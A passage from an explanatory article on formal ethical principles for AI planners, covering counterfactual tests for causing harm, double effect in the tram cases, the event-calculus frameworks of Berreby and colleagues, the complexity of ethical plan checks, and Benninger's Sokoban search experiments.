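In one example, a plan switches on an electric lamp and lights a candle to make an object in the room visible. Each action has the effect "room = illuminated". The object is visible only because the room is lit, so the light should count as a means. But if the program deletes the effect from only one of the actions, the other still lights the room. The object stays in the dark only if the program deletes both effects.

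This suggests deleting every occurrence of an action at once, but that fails for a toggle switch. Each press makes the fact "switch = pressed" true, and an exogenous event then flips the light and releases the switch. Suppose the light starts on, the goal is for it to end on, and the plan presses the switch twice. Deleting both presses leaves the light on, so they seem to have no effect on the outcome, even though deleting only one of them leaves it off.

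| Effects deleted | Lamp and candle: is the object visible? | Two presses: is the light on at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| First only | yes | no |
| Second only | yes | no |
| Both | no | yes |

The definition covers all sets of occurrences because testing only single deletions would miss the role of the light in the lamp-and-candle plan, and testing only the complete deletion would miss the role of the presses.

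The verdict on the switch is open to question, however, because the light was on before the plan began and the goal needed no presses. The test shows only that each press matters given the other, which is weaker than what people usually mean by a means. If each press gave somebody an electric shock, a principle against using harm as a means would rightly forbid the plan, but the more natural complaint would be that the shocks were pointless.

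### What the final state leaves out

Both tests compare final states. The total value that the utilitarian principle uses also depends only on the final state, sₙ:

u(sₙ) = Σ u(v=d), taken over every fact v=d that is true in sₙ.

A harm that has ended by the final state adds nothing to the sum. If the ward patients in the model fall asleep again before the robot finishes, the final state contains "patients = asleep", and neither test counts their bad night. Both tests also miss a harm that begins after the plan and the last scheduled event are over.

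The modeller therefore has to add a fact that records the harm, such as "sleep disturbed = yes". This fact is false at the start, becomes true when the robot enters the ward, and then stays true whatever happens. Lindner and colleagues point out that such permanent harm facts also reproduce a stricter version of Weld and Etzioni's rule, one that forbids causing harm even if the agent heals it later.

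A permanent record treats a harm that somebody repaired the same as one that nobody repaired. If the call button is disconnected for two minutes of cleaning, those two minutes still count against the plan after it is reconnected. The modeller could give lasting damage a separate, worse value so that repair still improves the total, but a rule that forbids all avoidable harm would reject the plan anyway. A single record also gives a minute without sleep the same value as six hours, unless the modeller adds facts for duration.

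Choosing which harms to record is therefore a moral decision. Most people would want a record of pain that a robot inflicted and later treated, but few would want one for every door it opened and closed again.

### Reading causes from the rules

Instead of rerunning the plan, a program can find out what caused a harm by following the written rules from each event to its effects, and from those effects to the next event that needed them. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, computer scientists in Paris, developed this approach using the event calculus, a logical language for describing which events make facts true or false.

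Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) presented their first version in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, where they added "automatic events". These are similar to exogenous events, but they occur when their preconditions hold instead of at set times. In the footbridge case, the program's output lists the push, the train's movement along the track and its crash into the man. The program also derives that this crash prevents the crash into the five people further on, and it marks the push as impermissible.

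A later version, *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017), gives a fuller rule for tracing causes. A fact is a consequence of an event if the event occurs and makes the fact true. An event is a consequence of a fact if the fact is one of the event's preconditions, the fact holds and the event occurs. Linking these steps gives a causal chain.

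In one test of the framework, a doctor chooses between experimental treatments. Of every 100 patients who receive the treatment called Beta, 30 recover and 25 die. With Gamma, 50 recover and 30 die, but 30 of those who recover do so only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. Gamma has the better balance of lives, but the program's version of the double effect principle allows Beta and forbids Gamma, because Gamma's deaths lead to the transplants that cure the other patients. The counterfactual test for means should agree, since without the deaths there would be no organs.

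If the program follows a chain instead of rerunning the plan, it does not have to try every set of omissions. It also judges the ruined blood sample correctly, because the chain leads back to the robot that dropped it, and avoids the mistake about Bob and Alice, because no chain connects Bob's wish to Alice's tea.

But a chain doesn't show whether the outcome depended on the agent. The same chain leads from the robot to the ruined sample whether or not the power cut was coming. Lindner and colleagues criticise the 2015 model for this, writing that it identifies causes by "simple syntactical means" without counterfactual reasoning. The 2017 framework also assessed only one action in each simulation, and Berreby and colleagues left plans with several actions to future work.

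Much of this criticism does not apply to Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's next paper, *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), which extended the framework to plans and added counterfactual questions to the causal chains. Once the program has found that an action led to an outcome, it can check whether the outcome would still be true without the action, whether anything else could have led to it, whether it was avoidable, and whether the action made it unavoidable. For the blood sample, such a program could report both that the robot ruined it and that it would have been lost anyway. The test by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel reports only that the plan did not cause the loss.

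The 2018 framework also treats an omission as an event, which occurs when an agent could perform an action but does not. A robot that watches a patient fall can therefore be a cause of the injury. An empty plan always passes the counterfactual test for caused harm, because it contains no actions to leave out. Condemning the robot that only watches requires a separate principle that compares its plan with other available plans.

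Berreby and colleagues also treat other people's choices separately. In their example, John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat then harms Sam. Pat causes the harm, while John only enables Pat's action. The planning model of Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel has a single agent, so it could represent Pat's attack only as an exogenous event, like the movement of a tram. If John's plan is "tell Pat", removing that action would save Sam, so the test would treat John as having caused the harm himself.

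The Paris framework avoids this result, but Berreby and colleagues did not want to settle what to call the relation between enabling an action and that action's results. The framework therefore follows a chain of causes only as far as someone's next decision. It can report that John enabled Pat's attack, but it has no single term for John's relation to Sam's injury.

Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) continue work on this approach with a framework called ACE (Action, Causality and Ethics), in which a program first works out what happens, then what caused what, and then applies a theory of what is good and right. Keeping these stages separate lets a researcher change the definition of a cause without rewriting the ethical principles. The Freiburg approach builds a counterfactual test into the definitions of the principles that forbid causing harm or using it as a means, so a dispute about preemption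 or about John and Pat is also a dispute about what those principles forbid.

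## What do different ethical principles say about the same plan?

A program that can trace what a plan causes still needs a rule to decide whether the plan is acceptable. Lindner and colleagues define six such rules for whole plans, which often give different verdicts on the same plan. Four of them allow a bystander to pull the lever in the tram case, but only one allows pushing the man off the footbridge.

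### Moral values for actions and facts

All six principles rely on a moral valuation, which the modeller adds to the planning model. It is a function u that gives a number to every action the agent can perform and to every fact:

u: A ∪ F → ℝ

Here A is the set of the agent's actions, F is the set of facts and ℝ is the set of real numbers. An action or fact is bad if its value is negative, neutral if its value is zero and good if its value is positive. Exogenous events have no value, so a tram's movement is neither good nor bad, although a death it causes can be bad.

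Lindner and colleagues allow any real number as a value, not only −1, 0 and 1, because the utilitarian principle has to distinguish one death from five. Only that principle and the last condition of double effect use the size of the values. The others use only the sign, so they treat a bruise and a death alike if both have negative values.

The modeller values actions separately from their effects, so an action can be bad even if its effects are good. Krarup and colleagues give an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot wants an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can either beg him or lie that it will be decommissioned if it can't keep him healthy. Frank's health is good either way, but begging is neutral and lying is bad. This fits a deontological view, on which an act can be wrong whatever its effects.

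### Six principles

Let sₙ be the final state of a plan π, and let u(sₙ) be the total value of the facts in that state. Let H(π) be the set of harms in sₙ, meaning the facts with negative values. ⊆ means that every harm in the first set is also in the second. In this notation, five of the principles are short enough for a table.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
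| Deontological | none of its actions is bad | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in π |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state is better than its final state | u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′ |
| Do-no-harm | leaving out some of its actions would not avoid any of its harms | H(π) ⊆ H(π′) for every π′ made by replacing actions in π with the empty action |
| Asimovian | nothing else the agent could do would avoid any of its harms | H(π) ⊆ H(π′) for every sequence π′ the agent could perform |
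| Do-no-instrumental-harm | none of its harms is a means to a goal | no fact in H(π) is a means to a goal fact |

The do-no-harm and do-no-instrumental-harm principles use the counterfactual tests for causes and means. The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Lindner and colleagues added it in the 2019 version of their paper.

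The sixth principle, double effect, permits a plan only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The deontological principle permits the plan.
2. At least one goal fact g is good: u(g) > 0.
3. No goal fact g is bad: there is none with u(g) < 0.
4. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits the plan.
5. The final state is good on balance: u(sₙ) > 0.

Conditions 2 and 3 represent the agent's intentions, assuming that an agent intends the facts in its goal. Condition 5 is a weaker form of utilitarianism because it requires the final state to be good, but not necessarily the best available.

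The utilitarian principle can forbid every plan that reaches the goal, because it compares a plan's outcome with all reachable states, including those in which the goal fails. For example, if a robot's goal is to deliver a parcel but it only has time to either do that or put out a fire, the principle will probably forbid every delivery plan.

### The tram cases as planning models

The model of the lever case has four variables: whether the man on the side track is alive or dead, whether the five men on the main track are alive or dead, where the tram is (at its starting point, on the left track or on the right track), and whether the lever points left or right. At the start, everyone is alive and the lever points right, towards the five. The goal is "men = alive".

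The bystander can flip the lever or do nothing. An exogenous event called "advance" occurs at times 1 and 2. At time 1, it moves the tram onto the track the lever points to, and at time 2, it kills whoever is on that track. To save the five, the bystander has to flip the lever at time 0.

The footbridge model has two variables. The man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the five are either alive or dead. Pushing the man changes his value from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". "Advance" occurs once, at time 1, and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge.

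With the same values for life and death as before, acting gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4 in both cases. Pulling the lever has a value of 0 and pushing the man has a value of −1, but neither number enters the sum, which covers only facts. The principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permitted: pulling is neutral | forbidden: pushing is bad | permitted: there is no bad action |
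| Utilitarian | permitted: 4 is the best total | permitted: 4 is the best total | forbidden: −4 is less than 4 |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden: without the pull, the man lives | forbidden: without the push, the man lives | permitted: there is no action to leave out |
| Asimovian | forbidden: doing nothing would save the man | forbidden: doing nothing would save the man | forbidden: acting would save the five |
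| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted: the five live even without the man's death | forbidden: without the man's death, the five die | permitted: the five deaths serve no goal |
| Double effect | permitted: all five conditions hold | forbidden: conditions 1 and 4 fail | forbidden: condition 5 fails |

Lindner and colleagues give all the verdicts on acting, but only the utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian verdicts on doing nothing. The other three verdicts on doing nothing follow from the definitions of the principles.

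Whether the principle of double effect forbids doing nothing is debatable. Doing nothing lets the five die, so it fails to reach the goal and is not strictly a plan, and the principle may not apply to it. If the principle does apply, it forbids both pushing the man and standing still. The bystander on the footbridge then has no permissible option, which would be an odd result for a doctrine about when people may cause harm.

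### How the principles are related

Every plan that the Asimovian principle permits also passes do-no-harm. The Asimovian principle compares a plan with everything else the agent could do, including every version of the plan with some actions left out. If no alternative avoids a harm, none of those versions does either.

This proof by Lindner and colleagues assumes that the agent could bring about the result of every rerun. This assumption fails if skipping an impossible action also delays the tram, as it does under a literal reading of their rule. A harm might then disappear in the rerun even though nobody could have avoided it, and a plan could pass the Asimovian principle but fail do-no-harm. Benninger's version of the rule avoids this problem.

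The Asimovian principle permits nothing in either tram case because each option leaves a harm that the other would have avoided. This reveals that the agent faces a conflict but doesn't help resolve it, because the principle checks each harm separately and never weighs one against another. Even if the side track held a flowerpot instead of a man, and breaking it had a value of −0.01, the principle would still forbid both pulling the lever and leaving it alone.

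The alternatives also have to include sequences that fail to reach the goal. Otherwise the principle would permit pulling the lever, since every way of saving the five kills the man.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, even though it looks like a relaxed version of do-no-harm. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which can be turned into a hospital case. A robot has a switch that turns off the heaters in both a ward and a storeroom. A minute later, a badly designed controller opens the medicine cupboard if the heaters are both on or both off, and it also turns off the ward's heater in any case. The goal is to open the cupboard, and a cold ward is bad. The robot presses the switch, the cupboard opens and the ward ends up cold.

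Do-no-harm permits this plan, because the ward would have gone cold even if the robot had done nothing. Do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it, because the cold ward counts as a means to the goal. If the program deletes "ward heating = off" from the effects of the switch, one heater is on and the other off when the controller checks them, so the cupboard stays shut. This verdict is hard to defend, since the cupboard would have opened without the robot. Pulling the lever passes do-no-instrumental-harm but fails do-no-harm, so neither principle implies the other.

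### Verdicts that come from the modeller

The deontological principle forbids pushing the man only because the modeller gave pushing a value of −1. If the modeller changes this to 0, the principle permits the push, even though the same thing happens to the man. Similarly, for the lying robot, Krarup and colleagues generate the explanation that the plan is impermissible "because lying to Frank is bad", which repeats the label the modeller entered. A hospital with a settled list of forbidden acts could use such a check to enforce it, but the check can't help anyone who is unsure whether an act is wrong.

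Deontological philosophers usually give a reason why certain acts are wrong. In a 2018 paper, Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised one such reason, Kant's requirement never to treat a person merely as a means but always also as an end. Their version is based on how an action causally affects people, and they acknowledge that it can't deal satisfactorily with one of Kant's own cases.

What do-no-harm permits can also depend on the modeller's choices. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, replace the counterfactual test with a simpler one, under which a plan causes a harm if the harm is true in the final state and some action in the plan had it as an effect. Their lever model lists the man's coming death as a direct effect of pulling, so do-no-harm forbids the pull. In the 2019 model, the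 tram's movement kills him and no action has his death as an effect, so the simpler test would permit the pull.

Double effect depends less on the value the modeller gives to pushing. If that value is 0, condition 1 holds, but condition 4 still fails because the man's death is a means to saving the five. However, condition 4 depends on how the modeller divides the world into facts. The footbridge model combines the man's position and death in a single fact, "man = dead on the track", but his body stops the tram, not his death. If the modeller instead uses separate variables for where the man is and whether he is alive, the program can delete only the death. The man is then still on the track, the tram still stops and the five survive, so his death is no longer a means and double effect permits the push.

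Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that some harms are so close to an agent's means that it is hard to call them side effects, and reports that no clear solution has emerged. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further the agent's purpose, and whether the harm comes at least partly from that involvement. Pushing the man would meet this test under either version of the model, but the program would need to know which facts involve which people. Quinn held that such harm needs more benefit to justify it, but is not absolutely forbidden.

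### Rescuing one person out of ten

Condition 5 of double effect has a more serious problem. The case below is not in Lindner and colleagues' paper, but it follows directly from their definition.

A flood has trapped ten people, and a robot can reach only one of them. Each person is worth 1 alive and −1 dead. The rescue harms nobody, but the final state is worth 1 − 9 = −8. Since condition 5 requires a total above zero, the principle of double effect forbids the rescue, even though doing nothing would lead to a state worth −10.

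The other five principles all permit it, provided that the rescue itself has a value of at least 0. The total of −8 is the best available, the other nine people die whatever the robot does, and their deaths serve no goal. (If the robot could choose which person to save, the Asimovian principle would forbid every choice, because each death on its own would be avoidable.)

The problem is that u(sₙ) includes harms and benefits the plan doesn't cause, and the benefits can hide a harm. Suppose a plan saves one patient but kills three others as a side effect, and the model includes twenty people who are safe throughout. The final state is worth 20 + 1 − 3 = 18, so condition 5 holds, although doing nothing would have given 20 + 3 − 1 = 22. If the modeller leaves out the twenty people, the plan's total falls to −2 and the principle forbids it.

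The result also depends on where the modeller puts zero. If survival is worth 0 and only deaths have negative values, pulling the lever gives −1 and doing nothing gives −5. The utilitarian verdicts stay the same, but double effect now forbids pulling the lever. Condition 2 fails as well, because saving the five no longer counts as a good goal.

One repair would be to compare the plan with doing nothing:

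u(sₙ) − u(s₀ₙ) > 0

where s₀ₙ is the final state if the agent does nothing. The flood rescue then scores −8 − (−10) = 2 and passes. The plan that kills three patients scores 18 − 22 = −4 and fails, with or without the twenty other people. Pulling the lever scores 8 on the original scale and 4 on the scale where survival is worth 0, although condition 2 would need its own repair in the second case.

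Condition 5 is the same in the 2018 workshop version and the 2019 conference version. The abstract of the 2020 journal article, which Lindner lists as *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, mentions no change to the principles, but an abstract is unlikely to include that much detail. The 2022 paper by Krarup and colleagues uses only the deontological, utilitarian and do-no-harm principles, so it doesn't include or correct condition 5.

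### Double effect in philosophy

The philosophical doctrine avoids the problem of the ten people because it weighs the effects of an act rather than the state of the world afterwards. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation requires "a proportionately grave reason" for permitting a bad effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take this to mean that the benefit must adequately offset the harm. Other computer scientists have stayed closer to this idea. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) states the condition as requiring that an action's consequences be positive on balance. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), the 2017 framework by Berreby and colleagues forbids an action if its overall effects are bad. The nine deaths in the flood are not effects of the rescue, so they should not count against it under either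 formulation.

The doctrine is also narrower than the formal principle, because it covers only acts that cause serious harm, while the formal principle applies to every plan. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that killing an attacker in self-defence can be lawful if the defender intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than necessary. Philosophers have since used it to explain when seriously harmful acts may be permissible. Applying the formal principle to harmless plans can rule them out. Suppose the hospital robot's only goal is to reach its charging station, and the modeller gives that fact a value of 0. No goal fact is good, so condition 2 fails and recharging is impermissible. A program should therefore apply the principle only to plans that cause harm.

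Lindner and colleagues define a plan as permissible under double effect whenever the five conditions hold, but passing the test also establishes less in philosophy. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, writes that the classic principle can be taken to show only that an act is not wrong because of a particular evil it produces. The act might still be wrong for another reason, such as breaking a promise, so a user could mistake a limited result for full approval.

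The formal principle also contains no duty to reduce harm. In the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version, an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer argued that agents must accept extra risk or give up some of the benefit to limit the harm they cause as a side effect.

In the hospital robot example, suppose delivering the medicine is worth 5, waking the ward is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. Double effect permits the route through the ward because it contains no bad action, its goal is good, waking the patients is not a means to the delivery, and the final state is worth 4. But the corridor route delivers the same medicine without waking anyone, and its final state is worth 5. The utilitarian and do-no-harm principles both forbid the ward route. A planner that checked only double effect could therefore wake the patients unnecessarily.

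The right answers to the tram cases are also unsettled, which makes the cases an uncertain test of a principle. Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in a 1967 essay on abortion and double effect, where the person choosing was the tram's driver. She came to think that double effect explains such cases less well than the idea that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. In her view, the driver should choose the track with fewer people because he will kill someone on either track. A bystander who leaves the lever alone injures nobody and only fails to help. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote influential papers on the bystander's case, at first thought that the bystander may turn the tram, but argued in 2008 that this would be wrong. If her later view is right, the formal principle gives the wrong verdict on pulling the lever.

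### Double effect in a logic of intentions

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. This version applies to a single action and covers effects up to a chosen time horizon. The action must not be forbidden, and the agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones. No bad effect may be a means to a good one, and the net benefit must exceed a threshold, γ.

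The program calculates the net benefit by adding up the values, at each moment until the horizon, of only the effects that the action starts or ends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on versions of the tram cases with two people on the main track. Each death had a value of −1, everything else had 0, and the threshold γ was 0.5. Switching the tram causes one death and prevents two. If the prevented deaths count as effects that the action ends, the net benefit is 2 − 1 = 1 at each moment after the tram has passed, which is above the threshold. By the same method, rescuing one of the ten flood victims has a net benefit of 1, so it also passes.

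However, because net benefit is added up over moments, whether an action meets the threshold depends on how many moments are counted. An action with a steady net benefit of 0.1 per moment would fail after four moments and pass after six.

The program also uses a different test for whether a harm is a means to the good result. It removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, rather than deleting a harmful fact, and checks whether the good result still follows. In the footbridge case, removing the man leaves nothing to stop the tram, so his death is a means. Splitting his position and his death into two variables doesn't change this, because the program removes every statement that mentions him. When tested, the program permitted switching the tram and rejected pushing the man.

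This definition goes wrong when the harm and the benefit affect the same person. If a drug cures a patient but causes nausea, removing the patient also removes the cure, so the nausea would count as a means to the cure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two events share objects. They also sketched a separate definition for planners, based on the order of actions, which the example of Bob, Alice and the tea refutes.

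They also require that, if an action has bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to perform it. Lindner and colleagues leave this clause out, but *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) repeats it. The 2017 program does not check the clause, because that would require difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

### Do intentions matter?

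Govindarajulu and Bringsjord insist that a program must take into account an agent's intentions as well as its values. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of the cars has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car, which has no such intention, complies with double effect.

Many philosophers would take this example as an argument against the doctrine. James Rachels, Thomson and others objected that the doctrine makes the permissibility of an act depend on the character of the person performing it, with absurd results. T. M. Scanlon holds that a bad intention can show what is wrong with an agent's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. FitzPatrick (2003) replies in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* that Rachels and Thomson misunderstand the role of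 intention in the doctrine. He defends the doctrine by distinguishing a type of act from a particular instance of it.

People can hide their intentions, and a program that outputs only actions gives no reliable way to check its intentions, but a planner's goal is written in its model. This removes a practical difficulty in this dispute but not the philosophical one. Suppose two planners both return the plan "pull the lever". One planner's goal is that the five men live, and the other's is that the five live and the man on the side track dies. Double effect permits the first plan and forbids the second under condition 3, although the same people live and die.

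For a bystander deciding whether to pull the lever, Scanlon's view seems more useful, because the second plan is no worse to carry out than the first. But the second planner's goal is still concerning, because if the five could survive without anyone dying, that planner would still look for a way to kill the man. Condition 3 is therefore easier to defend as a check on the goals people give a planner than as a check on a particular plan.

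## How much computation does an ethical check take?

The six principles also differ in how much computation a program needs to check a plan. A deontological check reads through the plan once. A do-no-harm check may have to rerun the plan millions of times, and a utilitarian check may have to search through everything the robot could do. Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard each check can become, and Benninger measured how long one of them takes inside a real planner.

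### Polynomial time, co-NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows as the input gets larger, assuming the worst possible input. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) explains this with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good on its own requires checking each one once, so twice as many ingredients means twice as much work. But ingredients that are good alone can be horrible together. Finding the best salad by considering every combination of n ingredients means considering 2ⁿ − 1 salads. With 30 ingredients, that is more than a billion salads, which would take 34 years at one per second.

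The computation needed for the counterfactual test for harm grows in the same way, because a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible sets of omissions. A program that tried them all, rerunning the plan a million times per second, would need about one second for a plan of 20 actions, 13 days for 40 actions and more than 36,000 years for 60.

Three classes of problem matter here. All of them contain questions with a yes or no answer, such as "Is this plan permissible?"

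- **Polynomial time:** a program can always answer within a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's size, such as n or n³. Researchers usually call these problems tractable.
- **co-NP:** whenever the answer is no, there is a short proof of it that a program can check in polynomial time. To prove that do-no-harm forbids a plan, someone only has to name one set of actions whose omission avoids a harm, and a single rerun confirms it. Finding that set may take much longer.
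- **PSPACE:** a program can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes the other two.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method for any co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

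Lindner and colleagues obtained these results for checking a given plan:

| Principle | What shows that the plan is forbidden | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | a bad action in the plan | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | a set of actions whose omission avoids a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | a set of harmful effects whose deletion makes a goal fail | co-NP-complete |
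| Double effect | such a set of effects, or the failure of another condition | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | a better state that the agent could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | a state the agent could reach that lacks one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

### Why some checks are harder than others

A deontological check looks up the value of each action, so the work is proportional to the length of the plan. Four of the five conditions of double effect are also quick to check. Condition 4, which forbids using harm as a means, is harder, and checking the whole principle is as hard as checking that condition.

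Lindner and colleagues show that do-no-harm is co-NP-complete by starting from satisfiability, the hard problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. They turn a formula, such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)", into a plan whose first actions each switch one variable from false to true. Leaving out one of these actions leaves its variable false, so each set of omissions corresponds to one way of setting the variables. The next actions test each part of the formula and, if every part is true, remove a harm that was present from the start. A last action brings the harm back.

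The complete plan therefore always ends in harm. The only way to avoid the harm is to leave out the last action and a set of earlier actions that makes the formula true. The plan is forbidden exactly when such a set exists, so a quick do-no-harm check would also solve satisfiability quickly. The proof for do-no-instrumental-harm is similar but deletes effects instead of actions.

Utilitarian checking is harder because it contains the whole problem of planning. Lindner and colleagues prove this by turning any planning task into a question about the ethics of a plan with one action. For the hospital robot, the construction works as follows:

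1. Take the original task, in which the goal is "medicine = delivered".
2. Add two facts, g₁ and g₂, which are both false at the start. They could stand for a green lamp and a blue lamp being on.
3. Add an action a₁ that makes g₁ true and has no preconditions. The robot can switch on the green lamp at any time.
4. Add an action a₂ that makes g₂ true and has the original goal as its precondition. The robot can switch on the blue lamp only after it has delivered the medicine.
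5. Make "g₁ = true" the new goal. Give each lit lamp a value of 1, and give every other fact and every action a value of 0.
6. Ask whether the utilitarian principle permits the plan ⟨a₁⟩, which switches on the green lamp and does nothing else.

This plan ends in a state worth 1. The only better states, worth 2, have both lamps on, and the robot can reach one only if it can deliver the medicine. The principle therefore forbids ⟨a₁⟩ if the original task has a plan and permits it otherwise.

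The same construction works for any planning task and adds only two facts and two actions. A program that could always do the utilitarian check quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether a task has a plan. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that this question is PSPACE-complete, so the utilitarian check is at least as hard.

It is also no harder than that. A program can go through the possible states one at a time and, whenever one is worth more than the plan's final state, search for a way to reach it. This could take an enormous amount of time but little memory, because the program can reuse the same memory for each state.

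The proof for the Asimovian principle is even shorter. It assigns "medicine = not delivered" a value of −1 and checks the empty plan. The principle permits the robot to do nothing only if the robot cannot deliver the medicine, so the check must again determine whether a plan for delivering it exists.

In these two proofs, one of the plans under review contains a single action and the other contains none. A utilitarian or Asimovian check can be hard even for a trivial plan, because the difficulty comes from the number of alternatives. The difficulty of a do-no-harm check comes from the plan's length, so a plan with one action needs only one rerun, however complicated the hospital is.

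A better alternative proves that the utilitarian principle forbids a plan, but that alternative can be very long. In a model with thirty two-valued variables, the shortest plan that reaches a better state could in principle take about a billion actions. If the modeller allows only alternatives of a reasonable length, every better alternative is a short proof, and the utilitarian check drops into co-NP.

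*On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) found a similar drop in complexity for a related task, checking whether a single shorthand action can always stand in for some sequence of ordinary ones. The task is PSPACE-complete in general but falls into a lower complexity class when plans have a limited length. A robot with one night to finish its deliveries already has such a limit, so considering only alternatives of limited length would rarely change a verdict that matters.

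### Checking a plan, comparing plans and finding one

These results all concern checking an existing plan. Finding a permissible plan can be hard even when the check is easy. A modeller can satisfy the deontological principle by deleting every bad action, but the planner still has to solve the remaining task, which is PSPACE-complete in general. For do-no-harm, the planner has to search for plans and may also need a long computation to check each one it finds.

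Comparing two plans is much easier than proving that one plan is the best. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) studied planners that judge a plan by a ranked list of values. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) reports that a program can compare two such plans in polynomial time by simulating both and checking which values each one satisfies. Testing that no other plan is better is PSPACE-complete. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* accepts that, in practice, a planner often cannot guarantee its plan is the best.

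This suggests that an advisory planner could offer a more modest service. It could produce five plans for a nurse and identify which best serves the hospital's values, without claiming that no other plan would do better. The strict utilitarian principle does not allow this, because it forbids a plan if any better state is reachable, even one that no planner could find in time.

### A planner that searches for harmless plans

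Benninger modified the A* search method to look for plans that satisfy do-no-harm. For each state n, he added a moral penalty to the cost so far, g(n), and the estimated remaining cost, h(n):

f(n) = g(n) + w · m(n) + h(n)

Here m(n) is the largest number of harms in the current state that any one set of omissions from the plan so far would have avoided. The program finds this number by trying every set. The weight w sets how strongly the penalty affects the search.

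The penalty delays a harmful unfinished plan but doesn't rule it out, since a later action may repair the harm. When the search reaches the goal, the program runs the full do-no-harm check and continues searching if the plan fails. Benninger argues that this method will find a permissible plan if one exists. However, the plan may not be the most efficient permissible one, because the penalty can delay a more efficient plan that does temporary harm.

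He compared several versions of this method:

- The exact version reruns the half-finished plan with every set of omissions at every step of the search.
- A faster exact version stops as soon as it finds one avoidable harm.
- The approximate version counts every harm in the current state, whether or not the plan caused it.
- The candidates-only version ignores ethics during the search and checks only the plans that reach the goal.

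The test problems were four puzzles based on Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat, which dies if the player walks onto its square or pushes a crate there, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. He ran the puzzles in Fast Downward, an existing planning program, with a one-hour limit per run. The table gives the number of steps in each plan and the search times in seconds with a standard heuristic.

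| Puzzle | Steps, ordinary A* | Steps, with ethics | Exact | Exact, stopping early | Approximate | Candidates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | over 3,600 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 775 | 809 |

Ordinary A* took at most 0.006 seconds, but its plans caused a train crash in puzzle 1 and killed the cat in the other three. In puzzles 3 and 4, the short route goes over the cat, and avoiding the cat makes the plan more than four times as long.

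Puzzle 4 is the same as puzzle 3, except that a train crashes at time step 1 whatever the player does. This single change raises the time for the candidates-only version from 0.63 to 809 seconds, because of how the check deals with three kinds of plan:

1. If the final state contains no harm, the plan passes at once, without any reruns. This is what happens to the 22-step plan in puzzle 3.
2. If the plan has killed the cat, the program finds this out almost immediately. The first rerun it tries leaves out every action, the cat survives, and the plan fails.
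3. If the final state contains a harm that nobody could have avoided, no rerun will ever remove it. The program can permit the plan only after trying every set of omissions. A 22-step plan has 2²² = 4,194,304 subsets of actions, and the program has to go through practically all of them.

The candidates-only version examined 5,619 plans in puzzle 4. According to Benninger, it rejected all but the last very quickly, so it spent nearly all of the 809 seconds approving one plan. The approximate version's time supports this. It explored only about a fifth as many states but finished just 34 seconds sooner, because it had to do the same final check. These figures imply a speed of about 5,200 reruns per second, at which a 30-step plan with an unavoidable harm would take more than two days to approve.

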